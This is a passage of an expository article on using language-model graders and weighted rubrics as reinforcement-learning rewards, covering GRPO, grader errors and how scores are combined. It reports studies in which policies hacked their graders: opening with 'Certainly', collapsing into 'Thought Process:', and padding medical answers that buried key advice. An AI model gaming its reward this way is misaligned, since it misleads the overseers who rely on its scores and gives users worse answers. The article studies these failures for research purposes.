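# Text-only language-model graders as rewards in reinforcement learning

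## How a language model's grade becomes a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a procedure scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. A few lines of code can score a sum or a computer program. Responses to many other requests cannot be scored this way. For example, no simple rule separates every good description of a photograph from every bad one. Developers therefore often use a second language model as the grader. It receives the response and written instructions and returns a grade, which the training program converts into a numerical reward.

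The policy is the model being trained. The grader is the model that scores the policy's responses, though many papers call it a judge or verifier. A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually weighted, that the grader uses to score a response. A reference answer is the known correct answer, or a text description of it, which the training system holds. Modality means the kind of input, such as text, images or sound. A text-only grader receives only text, even when the policy works from a picture or a recording.

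### The training loop

A training step starts with a batch of prompts. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, sampling its words at random so that the responses differ, and the grader scores every response. A learning algorithm then compares the scores within each prompt and changes the policy's parameters to make the better-scored responses more probable and the worse-scored ones less probable. The next step begins with the changed policy. Training requires too many scores for human graders to provide. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained the first model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) for 10,400 steps of 512 responses each, which required about 5.3 million scores.

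*VisionThink* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this loop to train a vision-language model, a version of the open model Qwen2.5-VL. The policy received an image and a question and wrote 16 responses. The grader received only the text of the question, the reference answer and the policy's predicted answer. It was instructed to return 1 if the predicted answer matched the reference in meaning and 0 if it did not, accepting synonyms and paraphrases and allowing for unit conversions. Ordinary code added up to half a point for correct formatting.

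One of their examples, from a benchmark of questions about charts, asks for the gap in percent between a bad and a better scenario. The reference answer is 47. If the policy answers "47%", a text-only grader of this kind receives the question, both answers and its instructions, but not the chart. It therefore uses the reference answer in place of the chart and checks only whether the two answers agree. The benchmark's usual scoring script does worse here. It converts "47%" to 0.47 and rejects it, yet it accepts 46 because 46 is within five percent of 47.

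Yang and colleagues found no wrong verdicts from their grader in a user study of 1,000 cases. Such an audit measures a grader on a fixed set of responses. During training, the responses change in reaction to the grades, so a grader that passes an audit can still give wrong verdicts.

### Exact checks, reward models and prompted graders

DeepSeek used exact checks for mathematics and code. For mathematics, the policy had to put its final answer in a marked box so that a rule could compare it with the known answer. For code, its program had to pass a set of test cases. Rules that compare answers mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical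 to the reference. Test cases mostly err by accepting incorrect programs.

A reward model is a neural network trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer, and it outputs a single number. Its standards are encoded in its parameters, so people can't read or edit them. DeepSeek avoided using reward models for reasoning tasks after seeing policies exploit them in large training runs. It did use them for general requests, including a helpfulness model trained on 66,000 pairs ranked by another language model. It limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage because longer exposure seemed to lead to exploitation.

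A prompted grader is a general-purpose language model that takes its grading standards from its instructions, so a developer can change the standards by rewriting a sentence. Wolfe writes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that prompted graders tend to favour longer responses and their own responses, and that they struggle to grade answers to problems they could not solve themselves. Like test cases, and unlike rules that compare answers, they tend to accept wrong responses. On one set of mathematics problems that Gupta and Joshi report, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model grader rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi also report an exception, a learned scorer that accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

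In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a game. They fitted a reward function to the choices and trained the policy against it, because having people score every attempt would have cost far too much. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the human labels for harmfulness with a language model's. The model compared two responses using a written principle from a list of around ten, and a preference model learned from its choices. The language model's verdicts therefore reached the policy only indirectly, and people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. Rubric rewards remove the intermediate model. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a prompted grader score each response against criteria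 written for the response's prompt, and they treat the exact check as a rubric with one criterion. Wolfe also describes a constitution as in effect a rubric for safety.

### From grades to updates

Many of these systems turn scores into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard method trained a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how good a score the policy should expect. GRPO drops that network and takes the average score of the responses to the same prompt as the expectation. For a group of G responses with scores r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

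A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. The advantage sets the direction and strength of the push. A positive value makes the response more probable, a negative value makes it less so.

Suppose a policy describes a photograph four times, and a careful grader would give the descriptions 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.141, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the grader makes one mistake and gives the last description 0.9, the mean rises to 0.65 and the standard deviation to about 0.166.

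| Response | Correct score | Advantage | Score with one error | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | +1.41 | 0.7 | +0.30 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.90 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.90 |
| Fourth | 0.3 | −1.41 | 0.9 | +1.51 |

The worst description now gets the largest push. The mistake also spoils the treatment of the other three, whose scores were right: the best description loses most of its reward, and the update makes two middling ones less probable. (These figures use the population standard deviation. The sample version shrinks all of them by the same factor and leaves the order alone.)

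On a benchmark, the same mistake would have mattered little. It would have raised the average of these four scores from 0.50 to 0.65, but over thousands of responses errors in both directions would largely have cancelled, and the responses themselves would not have changed. In training, the update makes the fourth description more probable, including whatever in it misled the grader. Gupta and Joshi make the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. When GRPO is used with whole-response scores, it gives every token in a response the same advantage, so an invented detail is reinforced as much as the accurate words around it. If the invented detail raised the score, later batches will contain more like it, and the grader will reward those too.

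The formula also determines which grading errors affect training. A grader that adds 0.1 to every response in a group changes no advantage, because the mean rises by the same amount. If all the responses get the same score, the prompt provides no learning signal. Only differences between responses to the same prompt matter, and dividing by the standard deviation can turn a small difference into a large advantage. Scores of 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 give the first response an advantage of +1.73, more than the best description received in the example above, where it led by 0.2. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same effect for questions that the policy answers almost always correctly or almost always incorrectly. With grades of 0 and 1 and a group of 16, a single false credit among fifteen failures yields an advantage of about +3.87,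 so undeserved credit has the strongest effect on prompts that the policy cannot yet handle.

GRPO limits how fast the policy changes in two ways. It clips the change in probability that any one update can make, and it penalizes the policy for distance from a reference copy. Neither limit depends on whether the score was right.

### Bias, noise and reward hacking

Whether the mistake in the example does lasting harm depends on why the grader made it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, model a grade as a sum:

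grade = true quality + grader bias + noise

True quality is the score the response deserves by the developers' intended standard. Nobody can observe it directly outside artificial experiments. Grader bias is the part of the error that recurs with some feature of the response, such as its length or a flattering tone. Noise is the rest of the error, which follows no pattern a policy could learn. In the example, the fourth description has a true quality of 0.3 and an error of 0.6. If a second grading would have given 0.3, the error was noise. If the grader gives extra marks to any description that mentions the time of day, the error was bias, and the policy can learn to mention the time of day.

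The sum is a simplification because its bias term depends only on the response. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines a systematic error as one that can also depend on the prompt. This broader definition suits text-only graders better, because the same sentence can be true of one photograph and false of another, and without the photograph the grader's input may be identical in both cases.

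Reward hacking means raising the training reward without improving the quality it stands for. In terms of the sum, the average bias rises while the average true quality stalls or falls. Wang and colleagues use this definition and deliberately induce reward hacking by planting known biases in a grader. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines hacking by comparison with a base policy. For example, if the real goal is short commutes, a traffic controller trained to maximise average speed is hacking if commutes are longer than they would be with ordinary human drivers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a stricter notion, overoptimization, for the stage at which more training reward strictly lowers the true reward.

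*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a training reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. It proves that, across all stochastic policies, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant. Unhackable pairs of non-constant rewards do exist for restricted sets of policies, so whether a reward can be hacked in practice depends on which policies the training run can reach.

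In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues also worked out the effect of simple independent noise in the grade. Optimisation would partly select answers graded too high by chance, in proportion to the noise's share of the variance, so if quality and noise had equal variance, only half of each gain in the grade would be real. True quality would still keep rising. The fall they measured therefore needs another cause, or noise that doesn't fit these simple assumptions.

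If a pass-or-fail grader passes bad responses at a rate ρ⁺ and fails good ones at a rate ρ⁻, and its errors depend on nothing else, the learning signal is multiplied by J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ (the division by the standard deviation adds a further factor). When both rates are 20%, J is 0.6, so the policy still moves in the right direction, but more slowly.

Training runs support this within limits. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter policy to write short programs and inverted the test results for whole groups of responses, chosen at random. With 20% of groups inverted, the policy's score on the true tests stayed within one percentage point of the 0.890 it reached with clean rewards. At 30% it lost 2.0 points, though the confidence intervals allow for larger losses. They then replaced the tests with language models that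 predicted whether each test would pass. The policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, against 0.900 with the real tests. Each result comes from a single run, and the two graders differ in both the number and pattern of their errors, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause of the difference in scores.

Egashira and colleagues isolated the effect of checker errors in an artificial setting. They trained two small models on long decimal sums and planted errors in an otherwise perfect checker. Random wrong verdicts delayed learning but had little effect on final performance. They then made the checker accept any response that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but its accuracy levelled off early. When the word was "python", the policy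 learned to write program-like text with an arbitrary number in place of the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a clean checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". The outcomes differed so much because the policy could open with "Certainly" and still solve the problem, whereas it wrote the program-like text instead of solving it.

The error rate at the start of training did not predict the damage. In another of their runs, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one on either side, and learning stalled. When they limited the accepted range to one side, the checker made fewer errors at the start but the policy ended up worse, probably because every false credit now pushed it in the same direction. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) raises another reason a single error rate can mislead, which is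 that errors cluster by prompt. Two graders can have the same overall rate, but one that misjudges all the responses to a prompt in the same way produces no advantage for any of them, while one that misjudges a single response in each group produces many false advantages. Part of the clustering may come from differences in difficulty between prompts.

These errors were planted in an exact checker, but a prompted grader has unintended faults that policies also learn to exploit. In one training run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the grader tended to give credit for stock openings that introduce a chain of reasoning, and 94.26% of the policy's outputs turned into the two words "Thought Process:".

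## Scoring rubric criteria and combining the scores

A rubric replaces one broad question about a response with several narrow ones. The grader answers each question, and the training program combines the answers into the single number that GRPO uses as the reward. A badly worded question can lead the grader to a wrong answer. Even when every answer is correct, the worse response can get the higher reward if the program combines the answers badly.

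### Wording a criterion

A criterion is a written condition on the response, usually with a weight, that a grader can judge as met, partly met or not met. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) phrase each criterion as a yes/no question, which should be objective and cover a single aspect of quality. Gunjal and colleagues also require each criterion to be self-contained, so that a grader can apply it without consulting anything else.

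| Weak wording | Problem | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| States that the man wears a red hat and stands left of the bicycle | Two claims share one verdict | One criterion for the hat, another for the position |
| Names the colour of the car correctly | The grader needs the photograph or the answer | States that the car is red |
| Describes the chart well | Nothing definite to check | States that sales fall after 2020 |
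| Does not mention side effects (weight +1) | The weight rewards the omission | Mentions side effects (weight +1) |

If a criterion requires both the hat and the position to be right, a response that gets only the hat right should be marked "not met", but graders often miss this. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that satisfying only part of a compound criterion was a recurring way to get undeserved credit. Splitting criteria can also go too far, because a fact divided into four criteria counts four times.

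The second fault matters most for text-only graders. A criterion that contains the answer lets the grader compare two pieces of text. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) get the same effect by storing the correct value in a separate field, which the training program can show to or hide from the grader.

*Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) labels every criterion as explicit if the user's prompt states it, or implicit if the prompt only implies it. "Provide the answers in two sections" is explicit if the user asked for two sections, while avoiding unsupported claims is implicit in almost any request. The grader's instructions require a response to address explicit criteria directly but allow the grader to infer that an implicit criterion is met. Such inference is sometimes necessary, but it can lead the grader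 to credit a response with content it lacks.

It is easy to word a criterion for undesired behaviour so that its negative weight penalizes good answers. Two sample rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues each contain a "pitfall" with a weight of −1. The medical pitfall describes a fault, failing to mention the risks of correcting a patient's blood acidity too fast, while the science pitfall says that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something about solubility. A program that subtracts a point whenever a negative criterion is met would score the medical pitfall correctly but penalize science answers that avoid the mistake. Tyagi and colleagues avoid negative weights during training by asking the grader whether the response avoids the fault and making the weight positive.

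### Where rubrics come from

HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations, has about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. For Tyagi and colleagues, vetted contributors wrote 84,403 criteria for 10,000 tasks with images. Having people write rubrics on this scale is expensive, so many training sets use rubrics written by a language model. Gunjal and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3-mini or GPT-4o a question and a reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average.

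Yu and colleagues had several models draft a rubric independently, then merged the drafts, keeping only the criteria that most of them shared. Where a trustworthy reference answer existed, the drafting model also had to confirm that this answer satisfied every essential criterion, because a rubric that fails a known correct answer must contain a mistake.

Basing a rubric on a reference answer seems to matter more than whether a person or a model writes it. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. Policies trained with human-written rubrics scored 34.8%, compared with 35.9% for model-written rubrics based on reference answers and 32.0% for model-written rubrics produced without them.

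Viswanathan and colleagues found a partial substitute for the reference answer in tasks that lack one. Models of different sizes answer the instruction, and a larger model then lists the ways such answers can fail. In a manual check of 50 instructions, these lists scored 90.0 for keeping to one aspect per item, against 68.0 for lists that the model wrote from the instruction alone.

### Scoring each criterion

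The simplest score is yes or no. Yu and colleagues use 0, 0.5 and 1 for criteria that need a judgement about meaning, where 0.5 covers an answer that is incomplete or has minor errors. Viswanathan and colleagues ask the grader for a number from 0 to 100 and average 25 samples. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the probabilities that the grader assigns to "Yes" and "No" instead of using a written verdict. GRPO cannot learn from ties between responses to the same prompt, and finer scores produce fewer of them. But finer scores can also turn small differences in the grader's confidence into differences in reward.

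A grader can judge all the criteria in one call, as in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), or one criterion per call. With 16 responses per prompt and an average of 8.4 criteria, the second method takes about 134 calls per prompt. Tyagi and colleagues tested using one call for each category of criteria, such as perception or style. The rankings then agreed less well with those of a stronger grader, and the grader tended to merge or skip criteria. They kept one criterion per call and asked for a sentence of reasoning before each verdict. Without that sentence, their smallest grader agreed with the stronger one just as often, at 91.4%, but ranked the graded models in a different order.

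### The weighted sum

Mahmoud and colleagues combine yes/no verdicts using a weight w_k for each criterion k, which is positive if the criterion describes something desired and negative if it describes a fault. The verdict g_k is 1 if the grader finds that the criterion's description fits the response and 0 if not.

R = [ Σ_(w_k > 0) w_k · g_k + Σ_(w_k < 0) |w_k| · (1 − g_k) ] / Σ |w_k|

A response earns the absolute value of a criterion's weight by meeting a desired criterion or avoiding a fault. Dividing the total by the sum of the absolute weights keeps the reward between 0 and 1. Suppose a rubric has two desired criteria weighted 5 and 3 and a fault weighted −2. A response that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the fault earns 5 + 0 + 2 out of 10, or 0.7. Committing the fault would have reduced the reward to 0.5.

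*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes another common version, which subtracts the weight of each fault, divides by the positive weights alone and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. The same response then scores 5/8, or 0.625, if it avoids the fault and 3/8, or 0.375, if it commits it. An empty response scores 0.2 under the first formula for avoiding the fault, and 0 under the second. These differences mostly disappear in GRPO because, before clipping, one score is a linear rescaling of the other, and the advantage formula removes any shift or change of scale within a group. Only the clipping can change the update, because all responses whose faults outweigh their merits score 0, even when some are worse than others.

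Adding up several verdicts also reduces random error. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the criterion scores have independent errors of equal variance, the variance of the total shrinks by a factor of (Σw)² / Σw². For weights of 5, 3 and 2, the factor is 100/38, or about 2.6, compared with 3 for equal weights. Errors that the criteria share, such as a preference for confident wording, do not average out.

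A criterion's actual influence depends on the grader as well as the written weight. Fan and colleagues define a criterion's gain as the average score the grader gives to responses that meet it minus the average for those that do not. The effective weight is the written weight multiplied by the gain. For yes/no verdicts, the gain equals the factor J from the previous section, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates. If a grader has a gain of 0.4 on a criterion with weight 5 and 0.9 on one with weight 3, the effective weights are 2.0 and 2.7, so the criterion meant to matter less has more influence.

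Fan and colleagues tried equalizing the gains by using the true labels to rescale a seven-billion-parameter grader's scores on a fixed set of responses. This made the rankings worse. The share of groups in perfect order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gain also magnifies that criterion's noise. They had more success limiting how far any one criterion can separate two responses. Their method estimates a typical low and a typical high score from the current group and clips scores to that range.

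### One overall grade instead of a sum

A grader can also read the whole rubric and return a single grade, so there is no formula to tune. Gunjal and colleagues compared the two methods by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. In the summed version, the grader gave a yes/no verdict on each criterion, and the weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.9 for pitfalls, 0.7 for important criteria and 0.3 for optional ones. In the other, it saw the same criteria and returned one grade from 1 to 10.

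They also trained policies on three simpler rewards: a grade from 1 to 10 with no rubric, a grade from 1 to 10 based on comparison with a reference answer, and a sum over four generic criteria used for every prompt.

The single grade given after reading the rubric worked best overall. Compared with the grade given without a rubric, it brought relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. It also beat the comparison with a reference answer by a small but consistent margin. The generic criteria did poorly because they missed what each prompt required. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench responses, so some of the 31% may reflect answers fitted to that grader. This is less of a concern for GPQA-Diamond because its questions have known answers.

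In a comparison on medical data, the rubric helped the smaller grader more. It raised the result from 22.0% to 26.7% with a 7-billion-parameter grader and from 24.9% to 25.0% with a 14-billion-parameter one.

The details of the weighting mattered less than expected. On the set of 1,000 HealthBench prompts, a policy trained with the full rubrics scored 37.2%. Removing the importance labels raised this to 38.8%, removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%, and keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls had no effect because models struggle to predict which mistakes a policy will make. The pitfalls' inconsistent wording may be another reason.

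A grader that gives one overall grade can treat a serious failure as decisive, which a fixed sum of criterion scores cannot do. But nobody can trace the grade to a criterion afterwards. Ties are also unavoidable when there are 16 responses and only ten possible grades.

### Checklists as a source of preferences

Viswanathan and colleagues used rubrics to train a policy with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of a preferred response relative to another. They produced checklists for 130,000 real user instructions and had the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write two responses to each instruction. A 72-billion-parameter grader scored each response on every checklist item. For conditions that a program can test, such as the presence of a keyword, they averaged the grader's score with the program's result. They labeled the response with the higher weighted average over the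 items as preferred, and trained on only the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item.

The grader therefore finished scoring before training began, so the policy could not adapt to its errors over successive rounds as it can in GRPO. Even so, policies in early experiments sometimes exploited the grader by writing a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself. Viswanathan and colleagues then added to every checklist an item requiring a direct answer without off-topic material.

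The policy trained with checklists improved on all five benchmarks. On InFoBench, which measures how many of a user's requirements a response meets, its score rose from 78.1 to 84.1. Training with the same grader but no checklist lowered the score to 76.1. Training with Skywork, a leading reward model, raised the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 33.5 to 44.8, compared with 36.2 for checklists. However, Skywork lowered the strict score on IFEval, a test of precise instructions, from 72.5 to 68.0.

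Skywork also chose the preferred response more accurately on a fixed test, by 9 to 22 points in the three categories where both have scores, but it was not the more reliable source of reward for training.

### Minor merits and major failures

In a weighted sum, each criterion adds a fixed number of points, however hard it is to meet. A response that misses a criterion of weight 5 can make up the points by meeting two easier ones of weights 3 and 2. Training on the sum therefore gives a policy no extra reward for meeting the hard criterion instead of the two easy ones, which are quicker to learn.

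*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that this raised the score of a four-billion-parameter policy trained on medical rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's detailed criteria. The policy's score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which test whether the response gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A language model applied both sets, so these scores are not clinicians' own verdicts. When told that a baby had a fever, the trained policy wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

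The incentive to mention medical items without discussing them existed before training. The researchers edited 300 answers from the untrained model and regraded them. Adding a bare mention of a relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

Cutting the length of answers by 42% left the physicians' score unchanged, so long answers alone did not explain the fall. Changing how the verdicts were combined did help. When the same criteria were grouped, and a group earned reward only if all its criteria were met, training recovered a third of the loss. Grading the list as a whole recovered nearly 40%, consistent with the advantage Gunjal and colleagues found for a single grade. The problem was not universal, since in writing and dialogue, graders without a rubric preferred the trained policy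 to the untrained one.

Yu and colleagues' rubrics divide criteria into essential and additional ones, with weights from 1 to 3. The essential criteria are mandatory, and the program combines the scores in two steps.

The first step spreads out scores that lie close together. For example, when a program compares transcriptions with the correct text, a transcription with one mistake and another with ten may both score above 0.9. For each criterion, the step stretches the range between the group's lowest and highest scores to fill a new range. The new range starts at 0 if the lowest score is below a threshold τ, and at 0.5 otherwise. It ends at 1 if the highest score is above τ, and at 0.5 otherwise. With τ at 0.5, scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.92 and 0.90 become 1.00, 0.81, 0.63 and 0.50. These limits prevent a group of low scores from being stretched to full credit. At this threshold, the step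 affects only criteria with finer scores than 0, 0.5 and 1.

In the second step, the program sets the reward to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. It also sets the reward to zero if the response contains repetition loops or mixes languages. Otherwise, the reward is the weighted sum of the rescaled scores.

Suppose a task has one essential criterion of weight 3 and additional criteria of weights 2, 2 and 1. Four responses to it might fare as follows:

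| Response | Plain sum | Advantage | Gated reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the essential criterion, meets all the others | 5 | +0.86 | 0 | −0.94 |
| Meets only the essential criterion | 3 | −0.12 | 3 | +0.47 |
| Meets the essential criterion and one of weight 2 | 5 | +0.86 | 5 | +1.41 |
| Meets nothing | 0 | −1.59 | 0 | −0.94 |

Under the plain sum, training reinforces the response that fails at the main task as strongly as the best one. The gate reverses this, but it also gives the first and last responses the same score. If every response to a prompt fails an essential criterion, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

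Tyagi and colleagues tested an all-or-nothing reward that gave credit only when a response met every required criterion. Training with it left a four-billion-parameter policy at 42.8% on their image tasks, compared with 42.6% before training. Training with a plain weighted sum raised the same policy to 47.1%.

The gate also makes the rewards depend more heavily on the verdicts on essential criteria. One false positive on these lets through all the credit for the additional criteria, and one false rejection removes it. Because the gate uses rescaled scores, whether a response passes also depends on the other responses in its group. With τ at 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 in a group that ranges from 0.3 to 0.95 becomes 0.46 and fails. In a group where the best raw score is 0.4, that best score becomes 0.5 and passes as partly met.

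Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter vision-language policy on three datasets and compared their full system with exact answer checks. The full system's averages over 15 benchmarks were 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 for the three datasets, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 for exact checks and 73.5 for the untrained model. Their system also used a specially trained grader and hid certain inputs from it, so these results do not isolate the effect of the gate. For both methods, they reported the checkpoint with the best average on those same benchmarks, which probably inflates both sets of scores.

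Other proposals represent the dependencies between criteria directly. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) builds a graph of the criteria for each prompt. Before adding up the rewards, it infers from the grader's scores how likely it is that each criterion is met, given the others.

### Giving weight to criteria that separate responses

A criterion has no effect on the advantages if every response meets it or every response misses it. Tyagi and colleagues sampled responses from two untrained policies on 1,300 prompts and found that about half of all criteria did not distinguish between the responses in this way. The same was true of roughly half of the most important criteria, despite their high weights.

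POW3R adjusts the weights during training. For each criterion, it computes the standard deviation of the verdicts across the responses, which is highest when half of them pass. It divides this by the average standard deviation for the criterion's category, averages the ratio with 1, and limits the result to between 0.67 and 1.5. After each pass through the data, the criterion's multiplier moves a fifth of the way towards that value.

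Suppose a category has two criteria of equal weight, and all 16 responses pass the first while eight pass the second. The target multipliers are 0.67 and about 1.48. After one pass the multipliers are 0.93 and 1.10, so the second criterion's share of the category rises from 50% to 54%. If the pattern persisted, that share would approach 69%. Each category's total weight stays fixed, and the evaluation always uses the original weights.

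Tyagi and colleagues stress that this spreads the rewards further apart, by 25% to 37% in their diagnostic. But GRPO divides by the rewards' standard deviation, so a wider spread does not by itself strengthen an update. If the responses' scores differ on only one criterion, changing its weight does not change any advantage. The method can help when scores differ on several criteria, because it changes the criteria's relative influence and can break ties.

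In training runs on six policies, POW3R had the best result in 24 of 30 comparisons. On the image tasks, the four-billion-parameter policy reached 48.8% with POW3R, 47.1% with the plain sum, and 47.9% with a version that only balanced the categories. About half of the gain over the plain sum therefore came from balancing the categories, which is a simpler change. POW3R also reached given scores in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. The grader in these runs was given the criterion and the response but no image, so the visual facts had to come from the contributors' criteria.

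### Graders with documents the policy never sees

A rubric can list only so many facts, so Bhattarai and colleagues also gave the grader a source document. A language model turned about 100,000 scientific and technical documents from the US Office of Scientific and Technical Information into questions with rubrics of 5 to 10 criteria. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, received only the question, while the grader received the question, the response, the rubric and the relevant passage.

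The grader could award any part of a criterion's weight. If it awards s_j out of w_j on criterion j, the reward is

r = Σ s_j / Σ w_j

If three criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2 points and a response earns 4, 1.5 and 0, its combined score is 5.5 out of 10, or 0.55. When the program could not read the grader's output, it gave no reward instead of guessing the intended score. Each training step needed 2,048 gradings, so Bhattarai and colleagues used a large model to write the rubrics once and a smaller one to apply them.

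The average reward on questions kept out of training rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, compared with 41.8% after ordinary training on example answers from the same documents. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, which the grader did not score, rose from 24.2% to 32.3%, while accuracy on a school mathematics test rose by less than one point. The starting score on GPQA-Diamond is about what guessing among four options would give, so some of the gain could come from answering in the expected format.

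All these figures come from a single training run. The same grader supplied the rewards and the held-out scores, so the rise to 71.7% could partly reflect answers that suit this grader. Bhattarai and colleagues did not compare its grading with that of people or other graders. They also did not train a policy with the same rubrics but without the passages, which would have shown how much the passages contributed.

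## Rewarding style and format

The form of a response includes its length, layout, tone and clarity. Ordinary code can check some of this, such as whether the output is valid JSON (a standard text format for structured data), stays under a word limit or mixes two languages. A short program can't judge whether a condolence letter sounds warm or an explanation is well organized, so developers describe the style they want in a criterion and have a grader apply it. Graders are also biased towards features of form that aren't in the criteria, such as length and confident wording, and a policy can learn to produce these too.

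A text-only grader can fully judge form because all the evidence is in the text. It needs only the caption and the request to check that a caption is one sentence long and free of jargon, whereas a grader needs the photograph or a reference answer to check whether the photograph shows a red car. Some criteria mix form with content, however. Whether a caption "describes the scene concisely" depends partly on what it leaves out, and how cautious it should be depends on how blurred the photograph is.

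A language model can judge responses poorly even when it has all the evidence. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, had people and twelve language models compare 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. They scored the models' agreement with people from 0 to 100, giving equal weight to the three possible verdicts (first better, second better, tie). The best model scored 58.5 on relevance but only 40.2 on naturalness, meaning which response sounds more human. Naturalness was this model's worst criterion, even though it depends only on the wording. The human judgments may be part of the reason, since annotators called 2.5% of the Hindi pairs equally natural but 95.1% of the French ones.

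### Criteria, penalties and conditions

The simplest way to reward style and format is to add criteria for them. Gunjal and colleagues prompted the model that wrote their rubrics to list style and brevity as optional criteria, which carried a weight of 0.3 against 1.0 for essential ones. Four optional criteria together therefore outweigh one essential criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that a policy can satisfy criteria for stylistic features with long, heavily formatted text. In the rubrics they analysed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something and only 8.6% rewarded leaving something out, so the rubrics did little to discourage such text.

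A penalty usually subtracts more from the reward as the fault grows, such as a fixed amount per word, while a condition sets the whole reward to zero when the response breaks a rule. Yu and colleagues used conditions to give zero reward to responses that fell into repetition loops, mixed languages, or exceeded a length limit, usually about 6,000 tokens. They also applied a condition when training their grader, because medium-sized models often struggle to produce verdicts with many fields. The grader's format reward was 1 only if its output was valid JSON with the right type of value in every field.

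The choice between these methods can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose a policy writes four responses that would score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 on content alone, and the best one switches language halfway through. The table shows the GRPO advantages if the switch makes that response fail a criterion with a tenth of the total weight, subtracts 0.4 from its reward, or sets its reward to zero.

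| Response | Content score | Advantage with a criterion | Advantage with a penalty | Advantage with a condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best content, mixes languages | 0.9 | +1.24 | 0 | −1.51 |
| Second | 0.6 | +0.16 | +0.82 | +0.90 |
| Third | 0.6 | +0.16 | +0.82 | +0.90 |
| Worst content | 0.3 | −1.55 | −1.63 | −0.30 |

With the small criterion, training still reinforces the response that mixes languages. The condition makes that response the least favoured of the four, but the update then barely discourages the response with the worst content. A condition also ignores how severe a fault is, so a response one token over the limit scores the same as one twice as long. Like the gate on essential criteria, it increases the effect of any mistaken verdict, so it works best for faults that code can detect reliably.

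### Training a plain style

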